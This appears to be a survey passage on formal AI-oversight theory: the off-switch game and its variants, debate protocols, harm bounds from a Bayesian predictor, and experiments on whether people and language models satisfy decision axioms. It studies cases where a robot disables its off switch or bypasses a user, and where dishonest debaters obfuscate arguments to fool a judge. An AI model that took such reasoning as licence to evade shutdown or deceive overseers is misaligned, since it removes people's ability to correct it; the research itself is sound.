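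Making the agent explore is more effective. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game. The result assumes that the game is computable. Wyeth and colleagues reach the same conclusion with more complete proofs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a framework for agents that learn alongside each other. It also notes that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally, and gives Thompson sampling as a remedy.

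Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent must take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy this kind of optimality by falling into a trap, a situation with low rewards from which it can't escape. Behaving optimally there may be easy, because nothing the agent does makes much difference. The guarantee covers only how well the agent does in the long run from its current position, and ignores any damage it did earlier.

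### Bounds on harm from a Bayesian predictor

A safety system could block an agent's dangerous actions using a Bayesian predictor that takes no actions itself. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proves bounds on the probability that an action will cause harm. The predictor has a set of theories about the world, and the proof assumes that one of them, *i*\*, is true and has a positive prior P(*i*\*).

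New evidence may temporarily count against the true theory, but it rarely does so by much. If we divide 1 by the true theory's current probability, the expected value of the result never rises as evidence comes in. Such a quantity has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ × P(*i*\*). On the same condition, whatever action the agent considers,

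true probability of harm ≤ max over *i* of [P(*i* | evidence) × P(harm | *i*)] / [δ × P(*i*\*)]

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so the denominator of the bound is 0.0005. If each theory's current probability times the probability of harm it predicts is at most 0.00001, the true probability of harm is at most 0.02. With a prior of only 0.0001, the same calculation would give 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Nobody can look up the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true, so anyone who uses the bound must assume a lower limit for that prior.

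A different bound keeps only the theories whose probability passes a cutoff and uses the most pessimistic of them. If the cutoff is below δ × P(*i*\*), the true theory always stays among them with probability at least 1 − δ. A lower cutoff is more likely to meet this condition, but it keeps more far-fetched theories, any of which can cause the system to block a harmless action.

Such a system could get stuck in much the same way as AIXI. A theory might agree with all the evidence so far but predict disaster from any type of action that the system has not yet allowed. If the theory passes the cutoff, the system blocks those actions, and the actions it does allow never produce evidence against the theory. This is safer than being stuck with a harmful policy, but it could make the system useless. Exploration would provide the missing evidence, but it would require allowing actions that the system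 considers too dangerous.

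## Theorems about human oversight of AI, examined by changing their assumptions

The bounds on harm from a Bayesian predictor concern an automated system that blocks dangerous actions. Other theorems concern oversight by people, who may switch an AI system off, judge an argument between two systems, or decide whether to trust a system's answers. These theorems make idealized assumptions about the people, the systems or the arguments. Later work has changed these assumptions one at a time, which shows how much each conclusion depends on them.

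### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

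Suppose the robot gives probability 0.9 to the action being worth +2 and 0.1 to its being worth −3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. If the robot waits for a human who always decides correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Because waiting has the higher expected value, the robot does not disable its off switch.

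Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and that it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Unlike the agents Thornley proposes, the robot can have complete preferences, because it accepts shutdown as information about whether the action is good.

The rational human enters the proof at one step. Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

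E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. For a rational human, π is 1 when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative. The first term then keeps every possible gain and drops every possible loss, so it cannot be smaller than the second. Nothing guarantees this for other humans. At the opposite extreme, lightning might cut the robot's power for reasons unrelated to *U*. Waiting to see whether it strikes is worth something between acting and switching off, so it is never better than both.

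Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 3 × *e* = 1.8 − 2.1*e*

Waiting is worth more than 1.5 only if *e* is below 1/7. If the human makes one mistake in five decisions, waiting is worth 1.38, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it waits only if the human errs less than about 1.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the robot is certain, waiting is optimal only when the human is rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

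People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To represent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human for whom

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 1, the human in our example wrongly stops the good action 12% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5% of the time. Waiting is worth 1.57, so the robot still waits. If β is 2, the error rates rise to 27% and 18%, waiting is worth only 1.26, and the robot acts at once.

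For this part of their analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to other beliefs and patterns of error. It also notes that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to ask but may ask too often to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a message about their preferences. A fully rational human still never gives the robot a reason to disable the switch. With a less rational human, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough, since the robot whose human errs one time in five is uncertain and still acts at once.

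The assumption that the human is rational was adopted only partly because the proof needed it. One identifiable step relies on it, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it strong, considered it untenable in many situations, and worked out what happens without it.

### A robot with the wrong model

The theorem also requires the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences to be sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can break this assumption. In its example, a robot chooses between a cautious option, worth 1, and a risky one, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. The robot's program has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it treat the −50 as +54.

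A faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human recommends, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and the risky option is worth −50. Even with the best possible outcome in every other case, the expected result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Giving the human an off switch does not help if the robot can choose whether to obey it. The faulty robot treats a shutdown order as evidence about which case it is in, but it assigns the wrong values to these cases and expects to gain by continuing in either one. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not apply, because no amount of evidence will correct the sign error.

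The result improves if programmers make the robot shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The human can order the cautious option first and a shutdown second. A working robot obeys the first order and produces 1. A faulty robot starts on the risky option, but the second order stops it and the result is 0, so the expected result is 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can reach its goal while avoiding every situation where the switch works, because a faulty robot will take that route.

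Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive. A large reward for shutting down would make a faulty robot shut down, but a working one would shut down too and do nothing useful. Programmers could instead compensate the robot for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down. Even a trivial drawback would then deter the robot from avoiding the switch, but a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts, would be enough to make it do so.

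One could reply that the robot should also have been uncertain about whether its own program was correct. Carey answers that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can compute with such a broad range of hypotheses. Designers would need approximations, which could contain errors too. People need an off switch most when the designers have made an unnoticed mistake, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases. Carey therefore calls the theorem "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommends looking for guarantees that depend on less, for example only on the correctness of one small, verified module.

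### Information that the human lacks

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

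| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A user with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 from saying yes and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects +2 and agrees. The overall expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any question concerns modern code, and agrees only when the version is 2.0. The expected value is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the two can achieve, so an assistant that shares the user's goals will sometimes bypass a perfectly rational user.

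Garber and colleagues show that the original result still holds, and always deferring is optimal, if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the user's observations already reveal. Never deferring is optimal if the user's observations are the ones that add nothing. For cases between these extremes, they give examples in which simple remedies make the assistant defer less: giving the user more information, giving the assistant less, or giving the two a limited way to communicate.

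Unlimited communication from the assistant solves the problem. If the assistant can tell the user which code it has, the user can allow exactly the two good combinations. This raises the expected value to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant can always defer. In practice, people often can't take in everything a system knows in time to make a decision.

Bypassing the user is good for the user in this example because both are assumed to want the same thing. Someone who wants an off switch in case the assistant's goals are wrong might prefer the policy worth 1 to the one worth 7/4. Garber and colleagues keep several other assumptions of the original game, including that it lasts for one decision and that asking the user carries no penalty. They report that Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this last assumption.

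### Debate before an ideal judge

An off switch is useful only if someone can tell when to use it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to judge work too complex for them to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human decides which system has won.

Their main theorem, as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) summarizes it, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge can do only computations whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question. Under these assumptions, such a debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the one the judge could handle alone.

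A board game shows how this is possible. Suppose an AI claims that White can force a win within 20 moves by each side. If a player has two options at every move, there are 2⁴⁰ possible games, or about a trillion. Instead of examining them all, the judge has the AI that made the claim play one game as White against an opponent, and checks who won. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. *Debate is efficient with your time* adds that the judge needs to read very little of a suitable debate, because the number of bits read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question.

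The theorem assumes that the judge always applies the rules correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should centre on learning, while acknowledging that it is "tempting" to infer that a person could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that real judges also have prior beliefs and biases that a debater could exploit. Its title states the main finding, but results varied between AI judges. In one comparison, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 85% to 90% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance.

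*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which debate could beat consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer, if the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. The gains were smaller when stronger models debated mathematics, coding and logic before weaker judges. The theorem is about whether debate can break hard reasoning into steps a judge can check. These experiments are better evidence that debate can supply missing facts than that it can do this.

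### Flaws that neither debater can find

The 2018 theorem also idealizes the debaters by requiring Black to find the winning reply whenever one exists, however hard that is. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what can go wrong when debaters have limited power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) use one of Barnes's examples to explain the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

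Let *x* be the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater, Alice, claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. Her opponent, Bob, must pick an interval to challenge, which Alice then divides further. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows *x* is not prime, so they know that Alice's argument has a flaw somewhere. But finding it means finding a factor of *x*, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Bob will almost certainly end up at an interval with no factor in it and lose. Obfuscated arguments like this one also appeared in Barnes's experiments, although nobody had designed them.

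In 2024 the same three authors had proved that debate works for debaters with limited computing power if they write out the complete argument in a form a person could check. Requiring the complete argument gives up much of the advantage of debate, which was that debaters could go straight to the disputed step.

Their 2025 protocol restores this advantage by giving Bob an easier task. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate each one's probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question the judge can answer. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, he will probably be wrong by only 0.1, so she gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove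 that Bob can always find estimates whose errors Alice can't exploit on average, without using much more computation than she does.

### The stability condition

The easier task also helps a dishonest Bob. He can attack a sound argument by expressing a little doubt about every step, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives small doubts. Suppose she divides a claim into *k* subclaims, and a rule *M* combines their answers, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, into an answer to the claim. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that *z*ᵢ is "true", given the answers before it. For *ε* between 0 and 1/2 and *ρ* between 0 and 1, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the decomposition (*ε*, *ρ*)-stable if, for all alternative probabilities *r*ᵢ:

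if |*p*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ| < *ε* for every *i* and all possible earlier answers, then |P(*M* = true, using *p*) − P(*M* = true, using *r*)| < *ρε*

The theorem requires this with *ρ* = 1/2, where each *p*ᵢ is 1 or 0 according to the correct answer.

Suppose three subclaims are all true, and the claim holds if most of them are. If Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true regardless of the earlier answers, then by his estimates the claim fails with probability 0.028. This is less than half of 0.1, so the decomposition is stable for *ε* = 0.1. If the claim instead requires all three subclaims, the probability of failure is 0.271, and the decomposition is unstable.

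The proof uses stability to show that an honest Alice can win. If Bob gives a low probability to a true claim, Alice divides it into subclaims. Bob must then either make a clear mistake about at least one subclaim or contradict his earlier estimate. If the argument is unstable, he can avoid both by being very slightly wrong about every subclaim.

However, the definition above does not cover every way for Bob to do this, because his doubts can be correlated. He might say there is a 15% chance that exactly two of the three subclaims are false, with each pair equally likely. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the majority fails with probability 15%, instead of the 2.8% it would be if his doubts were independent. The definition leaves out such estimates because, if the first subclaim is false, the second has a 50% chance of being false too.

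The appendix containing the proof uses a second version of the condition, which covers this case. It requires that if no subclaim's overall probability is wrong by more than *ε*, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most *ρε*, however the errors are correlated. In this version, *ρ* must be at least 1 if wrong answers can change the result at all, since Bob could doubt all the relevant subclaims together. For the majority of three true subclaims, *ρ* is 1.5.

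Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend stability as a natural requirement for questions without precise answers. Researchers who combine the results of many studies typically check how much the conclusion changes when they leave out any one study. This argument is reasonable for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence, but less convincing for claims that something never happens. A single leak refutes the claim that a program never reveals a password, however many of its functions are secure, and many claims about AI safety have the same form.

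Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to stabilize unstable arguments by supporting each judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. They prove that this works with enough independent evidence. If three independent pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if all three come from the same flawed data, they may always be wrong together, and the majority would be right only 90% of the time. The protocol can't check whether evidence is independent, so someone has to establish that in another way.

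The protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If a sound argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but an honest Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice on average. The proposed way to achieve stability replaces that assumption with independence. A failure of independence is more dangerous, because the vote may then make a false claim look well supported.

### Whether debate can do without stability

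Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove that under one further assumption, no other protocol can avoid the condition altogether. They rely on a result from the appendix of the 2025 paper, that the second version of stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity. Computer scientists already use this quantity, which measures how easily a few wrong answers can change a result without anyone noticing.

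Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by picking from the 66 at random. The sensitivity *ρ* is about 4. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake is enough to make the claim false. Bob's chance may then be as low as 1 in 50, and *ρ* is 50.

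Li and colleagues build this into the rules of a new protocol. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument, and if it is above an agreed limit, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If Alice's original answer is false, she loses with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ* after *d* levels. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, so about 300 repetitions would expose a false answer 99% of the time. The full argument would have 99³ final questions, or nearly a million.

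The new protocol also gives a stronger guarantee, that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 theorem covers only the average over many questions, and in it Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's.

Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol can do substantially better for a given argument if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. Even with an honest Bob and a view of the whole argument, the number of questions to the judge must grow in proportion to *ρᵈ*, provided that the final questions are all different. Stability was assumed because a proof needed it, but this result shows that the need is not peculiar to that proof. They conclude that further progress requires relaxing the assumption that human judgments can be learned only by asking, which all earlier theory of debate shares. Results about computer programs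 can be made stronger by using the program's code, but nobody has comparable access to a person's judgment.

This result doesn't show that stable arguments are common. If a true claim has only sensitive arguments, an honest Alice loses under the new rules too. She must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly. The protocol still treats the judge's final answers as true, so if people are systematically wrong about some type of question, Alice can win with a false claim that depends on such a question.

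### Safe, trusted and general AI

People may also rely on a system's answers because they assume it makes no mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time. The 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, has the same central proof but renames two of the three properties.

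| Preprint | Conference version | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Accuracy | Every answer the system gives is correct, but it may decline to answer |
| Trust | Trust by a set of people | People assume that the system has the property above |
| AGI | Human-level reasoning | Whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it |

The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's arguments about the limits of proof and computation. Suppose a system S judges whether programs always stop. In the simplest version, S always finishes and never answers at random. Consider a program that runs S on the program's own code. If S answers that the program always stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once.

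If S answered that the program always stops, the answer would be false. So if S never makes a false claim, it doesn't give this answer, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that S makes no false claims can therefore prove that the program stops. S can never give this answer, so a human can solve a problem that S can't.

Each property is used in one step of the proof. Safety, or accuracy, keeps S from giving the false answer. Trust lets the human assume that S is accurate. Without that assumption, people could prove only that the program stops if S is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to come from testing as well as from proof, so the human's solution may be only as reliable as the tests. Under the definition of AGI, one unsolved problem is then enough to disqualify S.

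Letting S assume its own accuracy would not help, because giving the answer "it stops" would still make that answer false. The difficulty comes from asking S about its own answer, and a person can face it too. Suppose we ask Maria, "Will you avoid answering yes to this question?" She is wrong if she says yes, but if she says no or stays silent, the correct answer was yes. Everyone except Maria can correctly say so, but this doesn't show that they reason better than she does.

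The result still holds under several changes to its assumptions. If developers train a new system to handle the troublesome program, there is a similar program that the new system can't handle. Allowing some error doesn't avoid the problem either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that always finishes and, unless it abstains, outputs "halts" with a probability within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. They prove that it always abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

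The word "safety" suggests a much stronger conclusion than the proof supports. By the preprint's definition, a system that always answers "don't know" is safe, and so is one that gives a poisoner correct instructions, but a system that misjudges a single chess position is unsafe. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a general AI must be harmful, and the preprint notes that people may rely on other, more practical interpretations of safety and trust.

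"Accuracy" describes the property the proof uses, which is that the system never makes a false claim. The theorem shows that such a system must fail to solve at least one problem that the people who trust it can solve. The third property, "human-level reasoning", is still demanding because it requires the system to match every proof that any human has. Maria fails a similar test when the question is about her own answer.

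The conference version adds a theorem closer to safety in the ordinary sense, in which the system must judge whether a program ever enters a state that people have defined as harmful. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that if the system always finishes, never enters such a state itself, and is accurate and trusted at this task, it cannot be a human-level reasoner at it. The theorem limits the system's ability to certify other programs. It assumes a harmless system, so it doesn't imply that capable systems must do harm. An overseer could respond by refusing to run any program the system can't classify. How much this sacrifices would depend on how many useful programs it excludes, and the theorem guarantees only that there is at least one harmless program the system can't certify. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that the system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems, but suggest that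 programs which consult the system about themselves may become plausible as AI systems become more general.

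## Experiments on whether people and language models satisfy the axioms

A theorem about rational agents applies only to people and AI systems that meet its conditions. Since the 1950s, experimenters have tested whether people satisfy some of the axioms of expected-utility theory. The best-known test concerns independence, the axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern left unstated. Later experimenters also asked whether people who violate an axiom think they have made a mistake.

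### Allais's choices

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices between gambles. We can picture each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Gamble 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because it makes them rich for certain. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because the prize is five times as large and the chance of winning falls only from 11% to 10%. No utility function fits both preferences. The first one requires

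*u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.89 *u*(100) + 0.01 *u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 *u*(100) > 0.10 *u*(500) + 0.01 *u*(0). The second preference requires

0.10 *u*(500) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(100) + 0.89 *u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides gives exactly the opposite inequality.

The two choices differ only in tickets 12 to 100, which pay 100 in both gambles of the first pair and nothing in both gambles of the second. By Savage's sure-thing principle, these tickets should not affect the preference. Independence implies the same. Let L be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 1 gives an 11% chance of 100, gamble 2 gives an 11% chance of L, and both pay 100 the rest of the time. Gambles 3 and 4 give the same 11% chances of 100 and L, respectively, but pay nothing the rest of the time.

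Allais stated only the total probability of each prize, without tickets. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that the argument against independence then also needs the assumption that people treat an 11% chance of L as equivalent to a 10% chance of 500 and a 1% chance of nothing. Someone who doesn't treat them as equivalent could make Allais's choices without violating independence. Most theorists still take the choices to violate independence, partly because alternative theories are easier to develop if they keep the equivalence assumption.

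Allais put two such choices to Savage over lunch at the Paris conference in May 1952, and Savage's answers contradicted his own theory. Savage wrote two years later that he still felt drawn to gambles 1 and 4. But after looking at the choices in a different way, he came to prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4, and he concluded that he had "corrected an error". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, accept that a person can reason their way to satisfying the axiom as Savage did, but deny that this lets economists identify errors in other people's choices. A violation doesn't show which preference to change, and Savage could also have satisfied the axiom by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2.

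According to Mongin, Allais meant the example as an argument about how a rational and prudent person may choose, and it later came to be treated mainly as evidence about behaviour. In Allais's own survey of about 100 people, 46% violated expected utility on these choices. Experiments published between 1968 and 1979 found violation rates from 27% to 61%. Most violators preferred gambles 1 and 4, and few preferred 2 and 3. If careless slips were equally likely in both choices, they would produce the two patterns equally often, so carelessness alone does not explain the results.

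### Whether people endorse the axiom

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tried to find out what people think of the axioms after reflecting on them. His subjects, 30 to 50 business people, first faced choice problems like Allais's. They then read two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One defended choices that satisfy independence, and the other appealed to certainty to defend Allais's choices, which violate it. The subjects said which answer they favoured and why, and they moved towards independence when MacCrimmon then interviewed them. However, Mongin notes that MacCrimmon did not report how many of those who moved also had reasons that matched their choices. An interviewer who means only to clarify a question may also persuade people.

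In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with written arguments and a second round of choices. Each of their 29 subjects read an argument against the choices they had just made. Few changed their minds, and 17 of the 29 made Allais's choices in the second round. In a second experiment, different subjects rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices mostly satisfied independence. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments.

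The first experiment was small and used hypothetical gambles, but a later repetition with 147 subjects and real money had a similar outcome. Sixty subjects violated the sure-thing principle before reading the arguments, and 61 did afterwards. Between the two counts, 32 subjects switched to satisfying the principle and 33 switched to violating it. The violations were at first split fairly evenly between the two possible patterns, but 50 of the final 61 were of Allais's type. The 32 who switched to satisfying the principle came equally from both patterns, while 31 of the 33 who switched to violating it adopted Allais's pattern.

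Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before showing them any particular gambles. They presented each axiom as a rule, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries, and 110 subjects, mostly students, decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. Either decision could affect their pay. The subjects then chose between lotteries that were likely to produce violations. When their choices broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave the conflict alone. Two of the six rules were transitivity and independence. The other four were:

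- Irrelevant alternatives: a lottery chosen from three is also chosen when one of the other two is removed.
- Dominance: if one lottery gives at least as good a chance as another of winning more than any given amount, choose it.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both leaves the choice unchanged. Allais's choices violate this directly.
- Consistency: make the same choice whenever the same pair comes up.

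| Axiom | Subjects who selected it | Of these, violated it at least once | Violations where subjects changed their choices to fit | Violations where subjects gave up the axiom | Violations left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
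| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

Overall, subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of violations and gave up the axiom in 13%. In a few cases, they changed their choices and also gave up the axiom, or revised their choices in a way that still violated it. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

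People might also follow any rule an experimenter shows them. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a reversed version of each axiom, such as "if A is chosen over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about one subject in ten selected a typical reversed rule, and those who broke one gave up the rule more often than they changed their choices. The contrast between the axiom and its reverse was weak for independence. In an online experiment with 500 people, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, both for independence and for its reverse.

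Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. Subjects were clearly more willing to revise their choices to satisfy an axiom than to satisfy its reverse for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Their own online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with a smaller effect. The lack of a clear difference is weak evidence about consistency, because subjects had broken its reverse only seven times, but stronger evidence about independence, for which the online experiment supplied hundreds of violations.

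*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) uses a modified design to test dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. The share of people who selected an axiom ranged from about 40% to over 80%, and nearly 70% of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional. Together, these experiments give fairly good support for transitivity as a rule that people want to follow. Support for independence depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question.

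### Conditions that finite experiments cannot test

Nielsen and Rehbeck did not test completeness or continuity. Their subjects had to pick one lottery from every set, so even someone with no preference gave an answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that this prevented them from identifying indifference.

No finite experiment can test continuity or Savage's P6 on its own. P6 requires that some division of the states be fine enough that changing an act's outcome on any one part leaves a given preference unchanged. Even if a thousand divisions fail, a finer one might still succeed. These conditions can have testable consequences when combined with others, as Schmeidler's theorem shows for continuity and completeness. But an experimenter who finds two incomparable options learns only that at least one of the theorem's hypotheses is false, not which one.

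Even the testable axioms can be tested only under a particular description of the options. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) note that an experiment on expected utility also tests the experimenter's account of the states and outcomes. They cite a result by Konrad Grabiszewski about problems with finitely many options. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a condition called monotonicity, the person maximizes expected utility under some set of states and outcomes.

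Allais's choices illustrate this. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, winning 100 million has utility 10, and winning 500 million has utility 12. Gamble 4 is then worth 1.2 and gamble 3 is worth 1.1, so the person prefers gamble 4. Gamble 2 is worth 10.1 and gamble 1 is worth 10, so the person should also prefer gamble 2. But someone who draws ticket 1 in gamble 2 wins nothing after giving up a certain fortune, and may bitterly regret it. If we count this as a separate outcome from simply winning nothing, with utility −20, gamble 2 is worth only 9.9. The person then prefers gamble 1 and maximizes expected utility in both choices.

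This description is fair only if the person really would feel such regret, which can't be determined from the choices alone. An experimenter who accepted every new description could never find a violation, but one who counts only money assumes that nothing else matters to the subjects.

### Language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether large language models have coherent values or merely repeat opinions, by checking whether a single consistent utility function can explain a model's choices across many scenarios. It reports that models' values become more coherent as the models become more capable, and concludes that models develop value systems that developers did not program.

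Researchers typically test transitivity by asking a model to choose between two outcomes, repeating this for many pairs, and looking for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. If cycles are much rarer than that, the model isn't choosing at random, but its choices may still have little to do with the outcomes. For example, if a questionnaire always lists outcomes alphabetically and a model always picks the first one, its choices are perfectly transitive, but the utility function fitted to them reflects only alphabetical order.

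Asking each question in both orders shows whether a model tends to choose an option because of its position. Cullen and colleagues found that the order of the options had produced part of their early results on shutdown. Averaging over the two orders doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that always picks the first option then chooses each outcome half the time, just like a model that is indifferent between them.

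Averaging over different wordings can also create cycles that no single wording produces. Suppose a model ranks three charities in the order A, B, C under one wording, B, C, A under a second, and C, A, B under a third. Each ranking is transitive, but if an experimenter uses the three wordings equally often and pools the answers, the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The same can happen with a person whose preferences vary from day to day, so a cycle in pooled data does not prove that anyone's preferences were ever intransitive.

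Completeness is harder to measure, because a model that has to name one of two options always seems to have a preference. If its answers split evenly when it is asked repeatedly, it could be indifferent or have a preferential gap. An experimenter can tell these apart by slightly improving one option, which should create a preference if the model was indifferent but may not if it has a gap.

Training affects how decisively a model chooses. Cullen and colleagues trained models to choose more randomly between shutdown times. Capable models therefore don't have to choose as if their preferences were complete, and measurements on today's models may not apply to models trained differently.

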